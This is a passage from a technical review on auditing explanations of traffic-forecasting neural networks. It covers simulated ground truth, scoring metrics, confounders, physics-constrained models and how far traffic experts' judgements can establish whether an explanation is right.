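Random slowdowns can also expose leaks, because a predictor that forecasts them before they begin must be receiving information it should not have. Sussek and Heindorf found their timestamp fault in a similar way, using an artificial task that the model should have failed. The model had to predict the current time from input in which every time difference was the same, but it was highly accurate. Their explanations attributed the predictions to a node that had no earlier events, which led them to the cause. The software filled in the missing events with a timestamp of zero, and this revealed the time.

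Researchers can also build a spurious correlation into a simulated network. For example, two corridors can share no traffic but follow the same demand pattern, so their traffic is correlated even though a blocked lane on one has no effect on the other. If an explanation attributes a prediction for one corridor to traffic on the other, either the model has learned the spurious correlation or the explanation is wrong.

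### A road whose influences are known exactly

The cell transmission model is simple enough to give some of the true influences without any reruns. For the example lane (free speed 100 km/h, capacity 2,000 vehicles an hour, jam density 120 vehicles per km), the flow from cell $i$ to the next cell downstream is

$$q_i = \min\{100k_i,\; 2000,\; 20(120 - k_{i+1})\}.$$

The first term is the traffic ready to leave cell $i$, the second is the capacity, and the third is the traffic that the next cell has room for. With cells 0.5 km long and steps of 18 seconds, the density in each cell changes at every step by 0.01 times the inflow minus the outflow. In congestion the third term is the smallest, so

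$$k_i(t+1) = 0.8\,k_i(t) + 0.2\,k_{i+1}(t).$$

In congestion, the new density depends only on the cell itself and the one downstream. In free flow, the first term is the smallest and the update becomes $k_i(t+1) = k_{i-1}(t)$, so the new density depends only on the upstream cell.

Repeating the congested update $n$ times gives the influence of the cell $m$ places downstream:

$$\binom{n}{m}\,0.2^m\,0.8^{\,n-m}.$$

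After 20 steps, or 6 minutes, the average distance is 4 cells, or 2 km, which matches the expected speed of 20 km/h. But the cell exactly 2 km away has only 22% of the influence, and the cells from 1 to 3 km away together have 84%. The calculation causes this blurring, since the underlying theory puts all the influence at 2 km. Cells 100 metres long would reduce the standard deviation of the distance from 0.9 km to 0.4 km. The auditor should score explanations against the blurred weights, because they describe the data the predictor learned from.

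### Scoring a small example

Suppose a predictor forecasts five minutes ahead on a congested road with detectors 2, 4 and 6 km downstream. At 20 km/h, the true delays are 6, 12 and 18 minutes, and the nearest readings are at 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The table shows how an explanation divides 100 points of credit, with the true influences in bold.

| Detector | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
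| 2 km | **26** | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 km | 11 | **20** | 6 | 2 |
| 6 km | 0 | 4 | 10 | **8** |

**Precision among the top $k$** is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked readings that are true influences. The top three readings here have 26, 20 and 11 points, and two of them are true influences, so precision is 0.67. A random ranking would average 0.25.

The **area under the ROC curve (AUC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen true influence ranks above a randomly chosen false one. There are 3 × 9 = 27 such pairs, and the true influence ranks higher in 24 of them, so the AUC is 0.89. Random ranking would average 0.5.

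**Error in implied wave speed** is the difference between the speed given by a line fitted to the explanation's peaks and the speed given by a line fitted to the true delays. The peaks are at 5, 10 and 15 minutes, which gives 24 km/h. The true delays give 19.8 km/h, so the error is 4.2 km/h, entirely because one peak is one reading too early.

It also helps to report the share of credit that falls on true influences, which is 54% here. The true delay at 6 km is 18 minutes, which lies between the 15-minute and 20-minute readings, so it would be fair to count both as true. The share would then be 64%. The *xaitimesynth* package (Baer, 2026) computes this share, AUC and other scores for artificial time series, but it is designed for classification, so a traffic auditor would have to adapt it.

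AUC can be misleading when few readings matter. If 20 of the 2,484 readings in a one-hour window are true influences and 100 false ones rank above them all, AUC is still 0.96, but precision among the top 20 is zero.

AUC can also score a correct explanation too low. A wave passes several detectors, so a predictor may need only the latest one. If the explanation correctly gives all 100 points to the 5-minute reading at 2 km, the other two true influences tie with the false ones at zero, and AUC is only 0.67. The share of credit on true influences is 100%, which describes this explanation better.

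### Separating method error from model error

A low score against the simulator's true influences could mean that the explanation is wrong about the predictor or that the predictor has not learned those influences. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes this objection to benchmarks that take their ground truth from the data. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) found that such benchmarks mainly measure the model and the explanation method together. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore scores explanations only for faithfulness.

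An auditor can separate the two errors by first applying the explanation method to the simulator's own function. For the congested cells, this function is a weighted sum. If the cell 2 km downstream has a density of 60 vehicles per km and the reference is 45, its attribution for a forecast six minutes ahead should be 0.218 × 15 = 3.3 vehicles per km. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients should both give this number. If they don't, the fault is in the software, the sampling or the reference, because no trained model is involved.

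Using a clear road as the reference makes the test harder, because which term in the flow equation is smallest changes between free flow and congestion. The function is no longer a simple sum, so two sound methods can give different answers. The auditor can still check sampled Shapley values against exact ones on a road of ten cells, which has only 1,024 subsets of inputs. SUMO does not suit this step because its inputs are vehicles, not detector readings.

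The next step is to explain the trained predictor. If the method scores perfectly on the simulator's function but produces the table above for the predictor, the early peak at 6 km probably means that the predictor has learned the wrong delay. However, a method can work on a simple function and fail on a neural network, so the auditor should check by changing the 15-minute and 20-minute readings one at a time. If the 15-minute reading moves the forecast more, the explanation has correctly shown that the predictor learned the wrong delay.

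*The Blame Problem* also discusses taking the ground truth from a transparent model, such as the weights of a logistic regression. For traffic, the auditor could train a linear predictor on the simulated runs and compare the method's explanations with the predictor's weights. This tests the method on a model that has learned from data, but a method that works on a linear model may still fail on the networks it was designed for.

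The clearest demonstration of both errors comes from climate research. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and realistic correlations between places. They computed the output as a sum of separate functions, one for each grid point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

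With zero as the reference, the true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. They trained a neural network on 900,000 maps and measured how well explanations of its predictions correlated with the true contributions on the other 100,000.

| Model explained | Variance explained by the model | Explanation method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | Input × gradient | About 0.8 |
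| Linear regression | 65% | Input × gradient | About 0.55 |
| Neural network | 99% | Integrated Gradients | About 0.8 |
| Neural network | 99% | Gradient alone | About 0 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the models, because both rows use the same method. In the last two rows, different methods explain the same network, so the methods account for the difference. The gradient scored badly because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to an input, not how much the input contributed to it.

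Mamalakis and colleagues consider the comparison fair only if the network reproduces the known function almost perfectly. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) sets the same condition for image-like data, and its network classified just over 99% of cases correctly.

Integrated Gradients would recover every $C_i(x_i)$ exactly, apart from rounding, if it were applied to the known function itself, because that function is a sum of separate terms. The shortfall from 1 to 0.8 must therefore come from the network, even though it explains 99% of the variance. The network probably divides credit differently from the known function among neighbouring points whose temperatures rise and fall together. Readings from neighbouring detectors in a queue are correlated in the same way, so an accurate traffic predictor could also score well below 1, even with a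 perfect explanation method.

### Planted causes and decoys

A more recent benchmark uses forecasting and includes an input that models may rely on even though a better one is available. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated windows of 96 time steps for four series and had models forecast the next 24. Each series had its own level and scale, a repeating 24-step cycle, and background waves that had no effect on the future. They added an event that did affect the future to a randomly chosen half of the series.

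The event was either a six-step pulse or a 24-step ramp. A third version added a weaker, noisy copy of the pulse elsewhere in the same series as a decoy. The decoy helps predict the future, but less well than the original pulse. Only the planted event counted as true.

The IB-Forecast paper leaves the repeating cycle out of the ground truth because the cycle is the same in every window and so doesn't explain what is special about one forecast. Its model, IB-Forecast, learns the cycle separately and then selects a small part of what remains. Without the separately learned cycle, AUC on the pulse task fell from 0.876 to 0.631, because the model used up its selection on the cycle. In traffic, the repeating cycle is the daily timetable. Subtracting one simulated run from another removes it from the true influences, so the auditor should also remove it from the explanation, for example by using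 average traffic at that hour as the reference.

The table gives the average AUC over three training runs.

| Explanation | Model explained | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in selection | IB-Forecast | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| Removing one short block at a time | IB-Forecast | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Integrated Gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Built-in contributions | PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
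| Attention and variable weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

The methods in the first three rows explain the same model, so differences in their scores reflect the methods. PatchDecomp is a different model, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its drop in score on the decoy task to its use of the decoy. Its forecast is the exact sum of the contributions in its explanation, so the explanation may have been correct and scored lower because the model used the decoy. PatchDecomp also forecast better than IB-Forecast on the pulse task, with a squared error of about 0.16 compared with 0.30.

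IB-Forecast itself relied on the decoy when the training penalty on selecting inputs was weak. With a penalty weight of 0.02, AUC on the decoy task was between 0.09 and 0.36, below chance. At 0.1, it was between 0.85 and 0.88. The explanation method was the same in both cases, and the forecast can depend only on the selected inputs and each series' level, scale and cycle. The low scores therefore reflect which inputs the model selected. A traffic auditor could create a similar decoy by adding a noisy second detector in the same queue.

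The choice of score also changes the ranking. On the pulse task, IB-Forecast tended to select extra readings around each event, so it scored only 0.471 on a measure based on precision, compared with 0.755 for PatchDecomp and 0.711 for removing blocks.

Zheng and colleagues designed the benchmark to match the assumptions of their own model, which probably helps IB-Forecast. For traffic, a bigger limitation is that each event affects only its own series, so the benchmark can test whether a method finds the right time but not the right neighbouring series.

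### Influences that spread through a network

Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi (2026), in *Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory*, simulated infections spreading between neighbours in five real networks of social contacts. The ground truth is when infections passed between neighbours, who was infected, and which links transmitted the infection. Two of the three models they explained, DCRNN and Graph WaveNet, come from traffic forecasting.

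Their method for links fits a simple equation to the model's internal states and scores each link by its coefficients. Its average AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for DCRNN and from 0.59 to 0.77 for Graph WaveNet. At finding infected people with Graph WaveNet, their method scored between 0.56 and 0.83, while saliency, a gradient-based method, scored between 0.12 and 0.37. Saliency was better than their method at finding the times of infection in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and network.

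These scores are hard to interpret because the models only had to distinguish the simulated infections from a version in which the infected people were shuffled at random at every step, rather than forecast the spread. In the simulation, infected people stay infected, but after shuffling they often appear to recover. A model could therefore succeed by detecting recoveries, without learning who infected whom, and an explanation that correctly reflected this would get a low score.

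A traffic version should ask the model to forecast speed at a particular detector, so that the forecast depends on the route the congestion takes. No published benchmark appears to do this and score the explanations against known causes. The closest traffic study is *Accident-Driven Congestion Prediction and Simulation* (2025), which used Shapley values to choose important accident features. It checked its congestion predictions against accidents simulated in SUMO, but did not check the Shapley values.

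### From simulated roads to real ones

An explanation method can pass in simulation and still fail on a real road, where traffic is less regular. In *Traffic Data Imputation using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Benkraouda, Thodi and colleagues measured how much worse a network performed on real traffic than on simulated traffic. They trained it only on simulated traffic to reconstruct a map of speeds from 5% of the vehicles. They then tested it on new simulated traffic and on recorded vehicle trajectories from Interstate 80 in California, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match.

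| Test data | Congested | Free flow |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Recorded | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The score fell by a third in congestion and by a tenth in free flow. Benkraouda and colleagues concluded that the network was better at congested traffic on both datasets, but their averages for the recorded data were better in free flow. They suggested that real congestion depends on things a simulator can't always reproduce. The network still found most of the congestion waves on the real road, so part of what it learned in simulation also applied to real traffic.

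*Purpose in the Machine* (2023) cites a comparison of SUMO with detector counts and crossing times in Ingolstadt, Germany. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) reports that SUMO had a realism score of 0.653 on a benchmark of recorded driving. That benchmark covers the movements of individual road users over eight seconds, so it is weak evidence of whether a queue spreads at the right speed over twenty minutes. Before using SUMO to judge explanations, an auditor should compare its wave speeds and jam durations with detector data from the road in question.

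The simulated data should also have the faults of real data. The auditor can average the speeds over five minutes, remove readings as often as real detectors fail, and leave some ramps without detectors. If an explanation method scores well on clean simulated data but badly after these changes, it is unlikely to work on METR-LA.

Varying the planted wave speed makes the test more demanding. On the example lane, lengthening the delay between drivers from 1.5 to 2 seconds lowers the wave speed from 20 to 15 km/h. The auditor can simulate traffic with each delay, train a predictor on each simulation, and check whether the speed implied by the explanations falls by about as much. If it stays the same, the explanations probably reflect a pattern built into the neural network or the explanation method.

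If an explanation method works well in simulation, that is a reason to use it on a real predictor of the same design. The simulation results do not show what the real predictor has learned, because it was trained on different data.

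## When explanation and physics disagree: finding the fault and repairing it

Suppose an explanation attributes a forecast mostly to a sensor so far away that no congestion wave could have arrived from there in time. The model may be relying on a spurious correlation, the explanation method may be misrepresenting the model, the sensor readings may be faulty, or the auditor may have expected the wrong physics. Each fault needs a different repair, and a developer who guesses which one it is could spend weeks retraining a model that worked.

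### Finding the fault

The auditor should test for these faults in order, because each test assumes that the earlier ones found nothing.

1. **The explanation method.** Replace the distant sensor's readings with real ones from another day and run the model again. If the forecast hardly moves, even when the auditor replaces the readings of correlated sensors too, the explanation is wrong. If it moves, the model does use the sensor.
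2. **The data.** Check the sensor's position, direction of travel and clock, then retrain the model on periods without filled-in readings. If the dependence disappears, the data were at fault.
3. **The model.** Find days when traffic at the distant sensor changed for a reason of its own, such as a crash or a closure. If the model forecasts an effect that does not happen, it has learned a spurious correlation.
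4. **The expected physics.** If the forecast effect does happen on those days, the influence is real and the auditor has overlooked something, such as a diversion or an unrecorded ramp.

Wrong expectations are common. In *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks*, Attari, Fan and Royset (2026) wrote 312 equations stating that vehicle flows should balance at points on Sacramento's freeways, but only 62 held closely enough in the measured data to use. An auditor who expected all 312 to hold would have blamed models for imbalances already in the detector data.

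### A link from twelve minutes away

*Unboxing the graph* (Tygesen, Pereira and Rodrigues, 2022) describes a real case to which these steps can be applied. Its model, trained on PEMS-BAY, computes a probability for every possible link between sensors from recent readings, samples a graph from these probabilities, and uses it to forecast the next hour. At 11:30 on Saturday 27 May 2017, traffic was slow at sensor 407360 on southbound Freeway 85, just after a merge. Three sensors had links into it with a probability above 80%. All three were about 12 minutes' drive away rather than next to it, and traffic there was more congested than at 407360.

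**The explanation method.** A link's probability does not measure how much the link contributes to the forecast. At uncongested sensors on the same freeway, the average probability of an incoming link was about 30%. With 324 possible senders, about 97 links are open at a time, and sensor 407360 had more than usual during the congestion. The three strongest links may therefore matter little. To test this, the auditor should close them in the trained model, average the change in the forecast over several sampled graphs, and compare it with the effect of closing three other links. A much larger change from closing the strongest three would suggest that they do matter.

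**The data.** The auditor should check that each of the three sensors is on the side of the freeway the dataset gives, because sensors on opposite sides are so close together that Tygesen and colleagues had to move them apart on their map. The auditor should also check that none of the readings was estimated from other sensors.

Tygesen and colleagues suggest that more distant sensors are more useful in an hour-long forecast because readings from immediate neighbours would soon be out of date. The distance is about right for that, since twelve minutes at 100 km/h is 20 km, which a congestion wave moving at 20 km/h covers in an hour. But a wave travelling up Freeway 85 would have had to pass sensor 402061, farther south, and speeds were normal both there and just before the merge. The queue therefore seems to have started at the merge, and no wave along this freeway connects it to the distant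 sensors.

That leaves vehicles arriving from the crossing road, drivers changing route, or shared demand. Shared demand is a strong candidate because this was the Saturday before Memorial Day, when many roads are busy at once. Crashes near the three distant sensors would help test these explanations. If the model forecasts a slowdown at 407360 after such a crash and traffic there stays normal, the model is at fault. If traffic there does slow, the auditor should look for the route that connects 407360 to the crash site.

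### Adjusting for a common cause

If the link comes from a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, one repair is to adjust for it. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and two unconnected roads are each slow on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry days. When road A is slow, the chance that road B is slow is 57%, because it is probably raining. When A is clear, the chance is 14%. Back-door adjustment calculates the chance separately for each kind of weather, then averages using how common that weather is overall:

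$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c),$$

where $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ instead of observing it. This gives 24% whether A is slow or clear, so the link disappears.

The sum needs a list of possible values for the confounder. CaST, a traffic model that uses this approach, learns a fixed set of environments as this list. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Unseen*, object that many confounders vary continuously and that nobody can name them all in advance. Their model, STEVE, represents the confounder as a weighted mixture of learned vectors. Extra training tasks make this mixture encode the location, the hour, the type of day and the traffic load. A second branch learns to exclude the same information, and the forecast combines both branches.

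However, STEVE's formula weights each value of the confounder by $P(c \mid X)$, its probability given the observed traffic, instead of by $P(c)$, so it does not carry out the adjustment. In the rain example, it gives 57% and 14% again.

STEVE may still cope better with unusual days. Ji and colleagues tested it on taxi and bicycle demand rather than road-detector data. On New York taxi data, they averaged the results from workdays alone and holidays alone. STEVE's mean percentage error was 16.3%, compared with 19.0% for CaST and 18.1% for AGCRN, which learns its own graph and doesn't adjust for confounders. On this test, CaST's adjustment did not make it more robust than an ordinary model.

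Another approach tries to separate the physical causes of traffic from noise. *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (He, Li and Ma, 2026) compares one such model, CCHMM, with others on PEMS03. CCHMM's average error was 28.4 vehicles, while an ordinary attention model from 2019 had an average error of 20.8.

These repairs also make explanations easier to misread. An explanation of STEVE's second branch alone would look free of confounders, but the forecast still uses the other branch. Excluding traffic load from the second branch may also remove the evidence of congestion that the auditor looks for in a physical test, because a queue is a change in load. The auditor should explain the final forecast and repeat the crash test on it.

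### Restricting the links

Developers can also limit which sensors may exchange information. He et al. cite STGC-GNNs, which replace distance-based links with links that pass a Granger test. A link passes only if one road's past readings improve forecasts for another. Two unconnected roads with the same rush hour can pass, so the test does not rule out a common cause.

A delay between two roads does not rule out a common cause. If a storm slows road A 15 minutes before road B, the test finds a one-way link from A to B with a 15-minute delay, although neither road affects the other. Adding rainfall to the test would remove the link only if the rain data were as prompt and precise as the traffic readings. If a model is built on a graph of these links, an explanation of its predictions could wrongly credit A with slowing B, and the direction and delay would look believable. The explanation could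 also never credit a road that the test had excluded.

He and colleagues accept that observed traffic alone cannot establish causes when there are hidden confounders. Their model, SGSAN, first learns a fixed directed graph, then learns attention weights under a training term that pulls them towards the graph. The first stage penalises cycles, and influence running both ways between two sensors is a cycle, so the penalty favours one direction for each pair. That conflicts with traffic physics, because the direction of influence reverses when congestion sets in. They report that relaxing the penalty made forecasts worse, so it may help accuracy despite this conflict.

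Tygesen and colleagues use a gentler restriction. They give each link a prior probability, which training can overrule at a cost. The cost has the same form as STExplainer's penalty for keeping links. In one version for New York taxis, every link had a prior probability of 10%. Raising a link to 80% costs

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} = 1.36.$$

This is worthwhile if the link reduces the sum of squared forecast errors, divided by $2\sigma^2$, by more than 1.36. The developer chooses $\sigma$, and a smaller value makes it easier for the data to outweigh the prior. The mean absolute error was 18.36 trips with a prior that favoured neighbouring zones and 17.54 with the uniform prior.

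On PEMS-BAY, the prior favoured nearby sensors, so a learned link between neighbours is weak evidence that the data support it. The links from sensors 12 minutes away are more informative, because they remained after training despite the prior. They show that the distant readings help forecasts, but those readings may help for the same reason as the readings from road A.

### Forcing flows to balance

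Attari and colleagues enforce physics on the forecast itself. Their network forecasts the next hour's flow at 318 places, and a final layer moves the forecasts to the nearest values that satisfy all 62 balance equations:

$$y = \hat{y} - A^{+}(A\hat{y} - b), \qquad A^{+} = A^{\mathsf{T}}(AA^{\mathsf{T}})^{-1}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ contains the raw forecasts, each row of $A$ subtracts the flow at one station from the flow at the station before it, and $b$ contains the average differences in the training data. Suppose the raw forecasts for two consecutive stations are 1,800 and 1,500 vehicles an hour, and the average difference is 100. The raw difference of 300 is 200 too large, so the layer lowers the first forecast by 100 and raises the second by 100, giving 1,700 and 1,600.

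The layer also changes explanations, because it makes each final forecast in this pair the average of the two raw ones, plus or minus 50. A reading that affects either raw forecast therefore affects both final forecasts, equally in free flow and in congestion. If an auditor finds that a forecast depends on the next station, the cause may be this layer rather than anything the network learned about queues.

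Attari and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation, which concerns training observations instead of current readings. An influence function estimates how the error on test case $t$ would change if training observation $i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(i,t) = -g_t^{\mathsf{T}}H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. With the final layer in place, each error passes through the matrix $\Pi = I - A^{+}A$ (here $I$ is the identity matrix) before it reaches the weights. For the two stations, errors of +100 and +100 pass through unchanged, while errors of +100 and −100 cancel completely. An observation whose only errors are of the second kind has no influence on training.

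They measured how much of each training observation's squared error signal the layer leaves. The average was 92.3%, with 94.8% in the morning peak and 89.1% at night. If the signal pointed in a random direction, 62 equations among 318 forecasts would leave 80.5% of it. They attribute the lower figure at night to larger forecast errors in light, variable traffic, but the fixed $b$ may be a better explanation. If the loss is squared error, the part that the layer removes depends only on how far the measured flows depart from $b$, since the forecasts always match it. Because $b$ is one average for the whole day, it is likely to be wrong at night, when few vehicles use the ramps.

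The layer reduced the average imbalance from 122 vehicles an hour to 0.0001, while the mean absolute error fell only slightly, from 267.2 to 263.7. To test the effect on explanations, the researchers ranked stations by how strongly their forecasts respond to the weight changes that most affect the test error. The top two stations were the same with and without the constraint, but most others in the top 30 changed rank. Rankings also changed when the researchers explained the constrained model's raw forecasts instead of its final ones. An auditor should therefore include the final layer in the explanation, because otherwise it will describe forecasts that nobody receives.

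Hiding the ten highest-ranked stations during training raised the constrained model's error to 389.8, compared with 265.2 when the ten lowest-ranked were hidden. The ranking clearly identifies stations that matter, but 26 of its top 30 are also among the 30 busiest. Hiding the ten busiest stations would have shown whether the ranking is any better than ranking stations by vehicle count.

### When a physics penalty does not help

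A developer can also add physics as a penalty, so that training minimises a weighted sum of the data error and the departure from traffic flow equations. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*, tested this on five-minute detector data from Utah. Their networks estimate the density and speed at a given place and time. One used the theory of Lighthill, Whitham and Richards, and the other used the ARZ model, which adds an equation for how drivers adjust their speed. They called a model a failure unless it was over 1% more accurate than both the network alone and the physics alone.

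Both theories failed the test, which required the penalty to reduce the errors in speed and density by more than 1% each. With the simpler theory, the penalty reduced the speed error by 0.6% but raised the density error by 0.2%. With ARZ, it reduced them by 1.2% and 0.5%. At each training step, the researchers also compared an update based on the combined loss with updates based on the data or the physics alone. The combined update was the best of the three in only 8.4% of steps for ARZ and 4.0% for the simpler theory.

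Lei and colleagues mainly blame the data. Standard numerical methods for these equations need a time step no longer than the fastest vehicle takes to get from one detector to the next. At 30 m/s, detectors 483 metres apart would need a reading every 16 seconds, but these data had one every 300. The same design had succeeded earlier with readings every 1.5 seconds. Neural networks do not strictly have to meet this time-step limit, but five-minute averages hide much of the motion that the equations describe. They can also make the departure from the equations misleadingly small, so a low penalty is poor evidence that a model reproduces congestion waves.

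Their other evidence is weaker. When they trained the ARZ network on the physics penalty alone, its relative error rose to about 1, the same as a forecast of zero everywhere. They took this as evidence that the physics term was invalid. But an empty road satisfies the conservation law perfectly, so training without data did not penalize the network for predicting no vehicles.

### Penalising effects in the wrong direction

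Afolayan, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *GSPINN*, use a simpler penalty. Their model predicts trip times in SUMO simulations of four road networks, much faster than running the simulator. They assume that trips should not become shorter when a road is longer, a bend is sharper or a signal cycle takes more time. For a set $F$ of such features, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\max\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_f}\right),$$

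which is positive only when increasing a feature shortens the predicted trip.

Without the penalty, the average violation was between 11.9 and 22.6, depending on the network. With it, the average fell to between 0.03 and 0.09. The mean error in trip time changed by less than 0.1 seconds on two networks and fell by 1.3 and 1.8 seconds on the other two, so enforcing directional consistency did not reduce accuracy. However, the violation score measures the same quantity that training penalised, so the lower scores show that the penalty worked but not that the model represents traffic better.

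One comparison also casts doubt on the score. Afolayan and colleagues built another model with non-negative weights and other restrictions meant to keep every effect in the right direction. If the restrictions covered the whole model, its violation scores would be zero. They were between 12.7 and 31.8, and on two of the four networks they were higher than without restrictions. Either the restrictions didn't cover part of the model, or the score includes something other than violations.

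The assumed directions can be wrong too. Afolayan and colleagues note that a longer signal cycle may shorten trips where signals are coordinated, so they chose a penalty that the data can overrule. They also computed Shapley values for the finished model and say these describe the model, not the causes of delay. If the values show longer roads increasing trip times, that is partly because of the penalty.

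### Agreement that someone built in

Agreement with physics is evidence of learning only if a model that had not learned the physics would be less likely to agree. By Bayes' rule, an auditor should multiply the odds that the model has learned a rule by

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{not learned})}.$$

If the design guarantees agreement, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. An untrained network with Attari and colleagues' final layer would satisfy the 62 equations as exactly as the trained one. With a strong penalty, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, while agreement is slightly stronger evidence if the design uses a prior that the data can easily override.

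The same argument applies when the rule is built into the explanation method. If a search considers only neighbouring sensors, or a verbal explainer discards candidates that violate traffic physics, the output will agree with physics whatever the model does, because the method forces it to. Running the method again without the rule would show how much of the agreement remains.

Built-in rules can still be useful, since a road operator may prefer forecasts in which vehicle counts balance. But to find out what the model has learned, the auditor needs predictions that those rules don't constrain.

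| Repair | Agreement that is built in | What the auditor can still test |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced flows | Vehicle counts match at the chosen stations | Direction and speed of congestion waves, compared with an untrained copy of the model |
| Traffic equations as a penalty | Small departure from those equations | Readings from detectors left out of training, and wave speeds measured from vehicle trajectories |
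| Penalty on wrong directions | Longer roads increase trip times | Whether a higher speed limit shortens trips, and whether the size of each effect matches new SUMO runs |
| Prior for nearby links | Links between neighbours | Delays, and links that training added against the prior |
| Granger graph | One road's readings improve forecasts for another | Forecasts after crashes and closures |
| Adjustment for confounders | One branch contains little information about time or place | Whether the final forecast still responds to crashes on unconnected roads |

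A developer can also create a test by leaving out part of a rule. If the rule consists of 62 balance equations, the developer could impose 52 during training and keep ten for testing. The test should compare the forecast imbalance at those ten places with the measured imbalance at the same hour, because real counts do not balance exactly. A model trained with none of the equations should take the same test. If that model does equally well, the first network learned nothing about the ten places from the 52 imposed equations.

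## What the judgement of traffic experts can establish

Several of the tests so far require local knowledge that traffic experts often have, such as whether drivers can divert from one road to another, whether a ramp lacks a detector, and which sensors tend to fail. But researchers have mostly asked experts whether they find an explanation useful, and people can find an explanation useful even when it is wrong about the model.

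### What researchers have asked

Jin and colleagues evaluated AttnAnalyzer, their tool for inspecting a traffic model's attention, in a two-hour interview with two machine learning engineers who worked on traffic models. The engineers had six and two years' experience, and one had helped to set the tool's requirements. Both had access to the tool before the interview. The researchers went through the case studies with them and asked how useful the tool would be at work. Both were positive, and one said that they currently had to retrain a model every time they wanted to know how much a feature mattered. The researchers did not test whether either engineer could use the tool to find a known fault.

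The case studies in the same paper show how knowing whether a forecast was accurate can easily influence a person's judgement of its explanation. In them, a developer called Jane investigates forecasts for road 113 in Ulsan. For an accurate forecast, the model attended to road 86, and Jane approved because the two roads had similar speed trends. For a badly wrong forecast, the model again attended to road 86, along with other roads, and Jane disapproved because these roads were too far away to be likely to have similar traffic. The model may have been right to use road 86 at one moment and wrong at the other, but Jane knew which forecast had failed before she judged the explanation.

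In *TrafPS*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) interviewed five experts about a tool that maps Shapley values for forecasts of taxi traffic in Chengdu, China. One was a co-author of the paper and another had collaborated on the project. The other three were among five outside researchers the team had invited. After a short introduction and a video, all five experts agreed that the tool was easy to use and would help with decisions.

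The collaborator, an analyst at a consulting firm, gave the most informative answers. The analyst advised against using forecasts to plan roads, because historical data already work well for that, but thought the tool suitable for emergencies. The analyst also hoped it would help convince senior officials who lack specialist knowledge, but those officials would be the least able to notice a wrong explanation.

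Feng and colleagues used different predictors to list the three routes with the most influence on each region. One neural network produced 1,752 routes and another produced 251, with only 116 on both lists. The researchers regard the overlap as a sign that their method works across models. They could have asked the experts a harder question about the other routes, since an expert on Chengdu's roads could have said which of them actually carry traffic into the congested regions.

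Other evaluations also focused on usability. *MARLens* (2024) describes a tool for inspecting models that control traffic signals. Ten traffic engineering students completed three tasks after a 20-minute demonstration, and the researchers assessed the tool's workflow, visual design and usability. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) describes a traffic-flow prototype for user evaluation, designed around a fictional user who monitors traffic. The prototype shows bar charts from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction.

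### Evidence from control rooms

The most realistic control-room trial tested forecasts without explanations. Finer, Van Vuren and colleagues (2013), in *STEP Project Evaluation Report*, describe how staff in Utrecht used a short-term predictor for five months while managing motorways in the central Netherlands. The predictor was based on the theory of Lighthill, Whitham and Richards. Staff thought only the first 15 minutes of each forecast were good enough, but the project found that traffic managers need forecasts of at least 20 minutes to support their decisions.

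The project also surveyed 15 control centres. About 80% were optimistic about short-term predictors, although only four centres had any experience with them. Nearly 75% wanted evidence of successful use elsewhere, and operators suggested that a predictor should include regular reports on its accuracy. An explanation of a predictor can't replace this evidence of how well it performs.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people notice how reliable a system is. Morar and Baber (2017), in *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management*, gave participants a traffic monitoring task with automated suggestions. When 25% of the suggestions were correct, participants ignored them and relied on their own judgement. When 81% were correct, participants tended to accept them, even when they were wrong. *Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019) found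 that participants in a similar task adapted to the automation's reliability without being told what it was.

This is sensible on average, but a traffic predictor is usually most accurate when the road is clear, so operators could learn to trust it over many quiet hours and then rely on it too much in a jam.

### What experts know and what they accept

Experts are worth asking because they know things the data leave out. *Operator Support in Traffic Management* describes how control-centre operators supplement traffic measurements with common sense, information about the situation, and rules of thumb. Intertraffic, a trade publication, describes events that call for such judgement, such as a power failure that disables dozens of traffic signals or a sports match that ends late. An operator who knew about the match could explain why two distant roads filled up together.

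Researchers can use traffic experts' knowledge without asking them to approve explanations. Researchers on SPEEDD, a European traffic forecasting project, visited the control centre for Grenoble's South Ring and analysed the operators' work to decide what the project's system should do.

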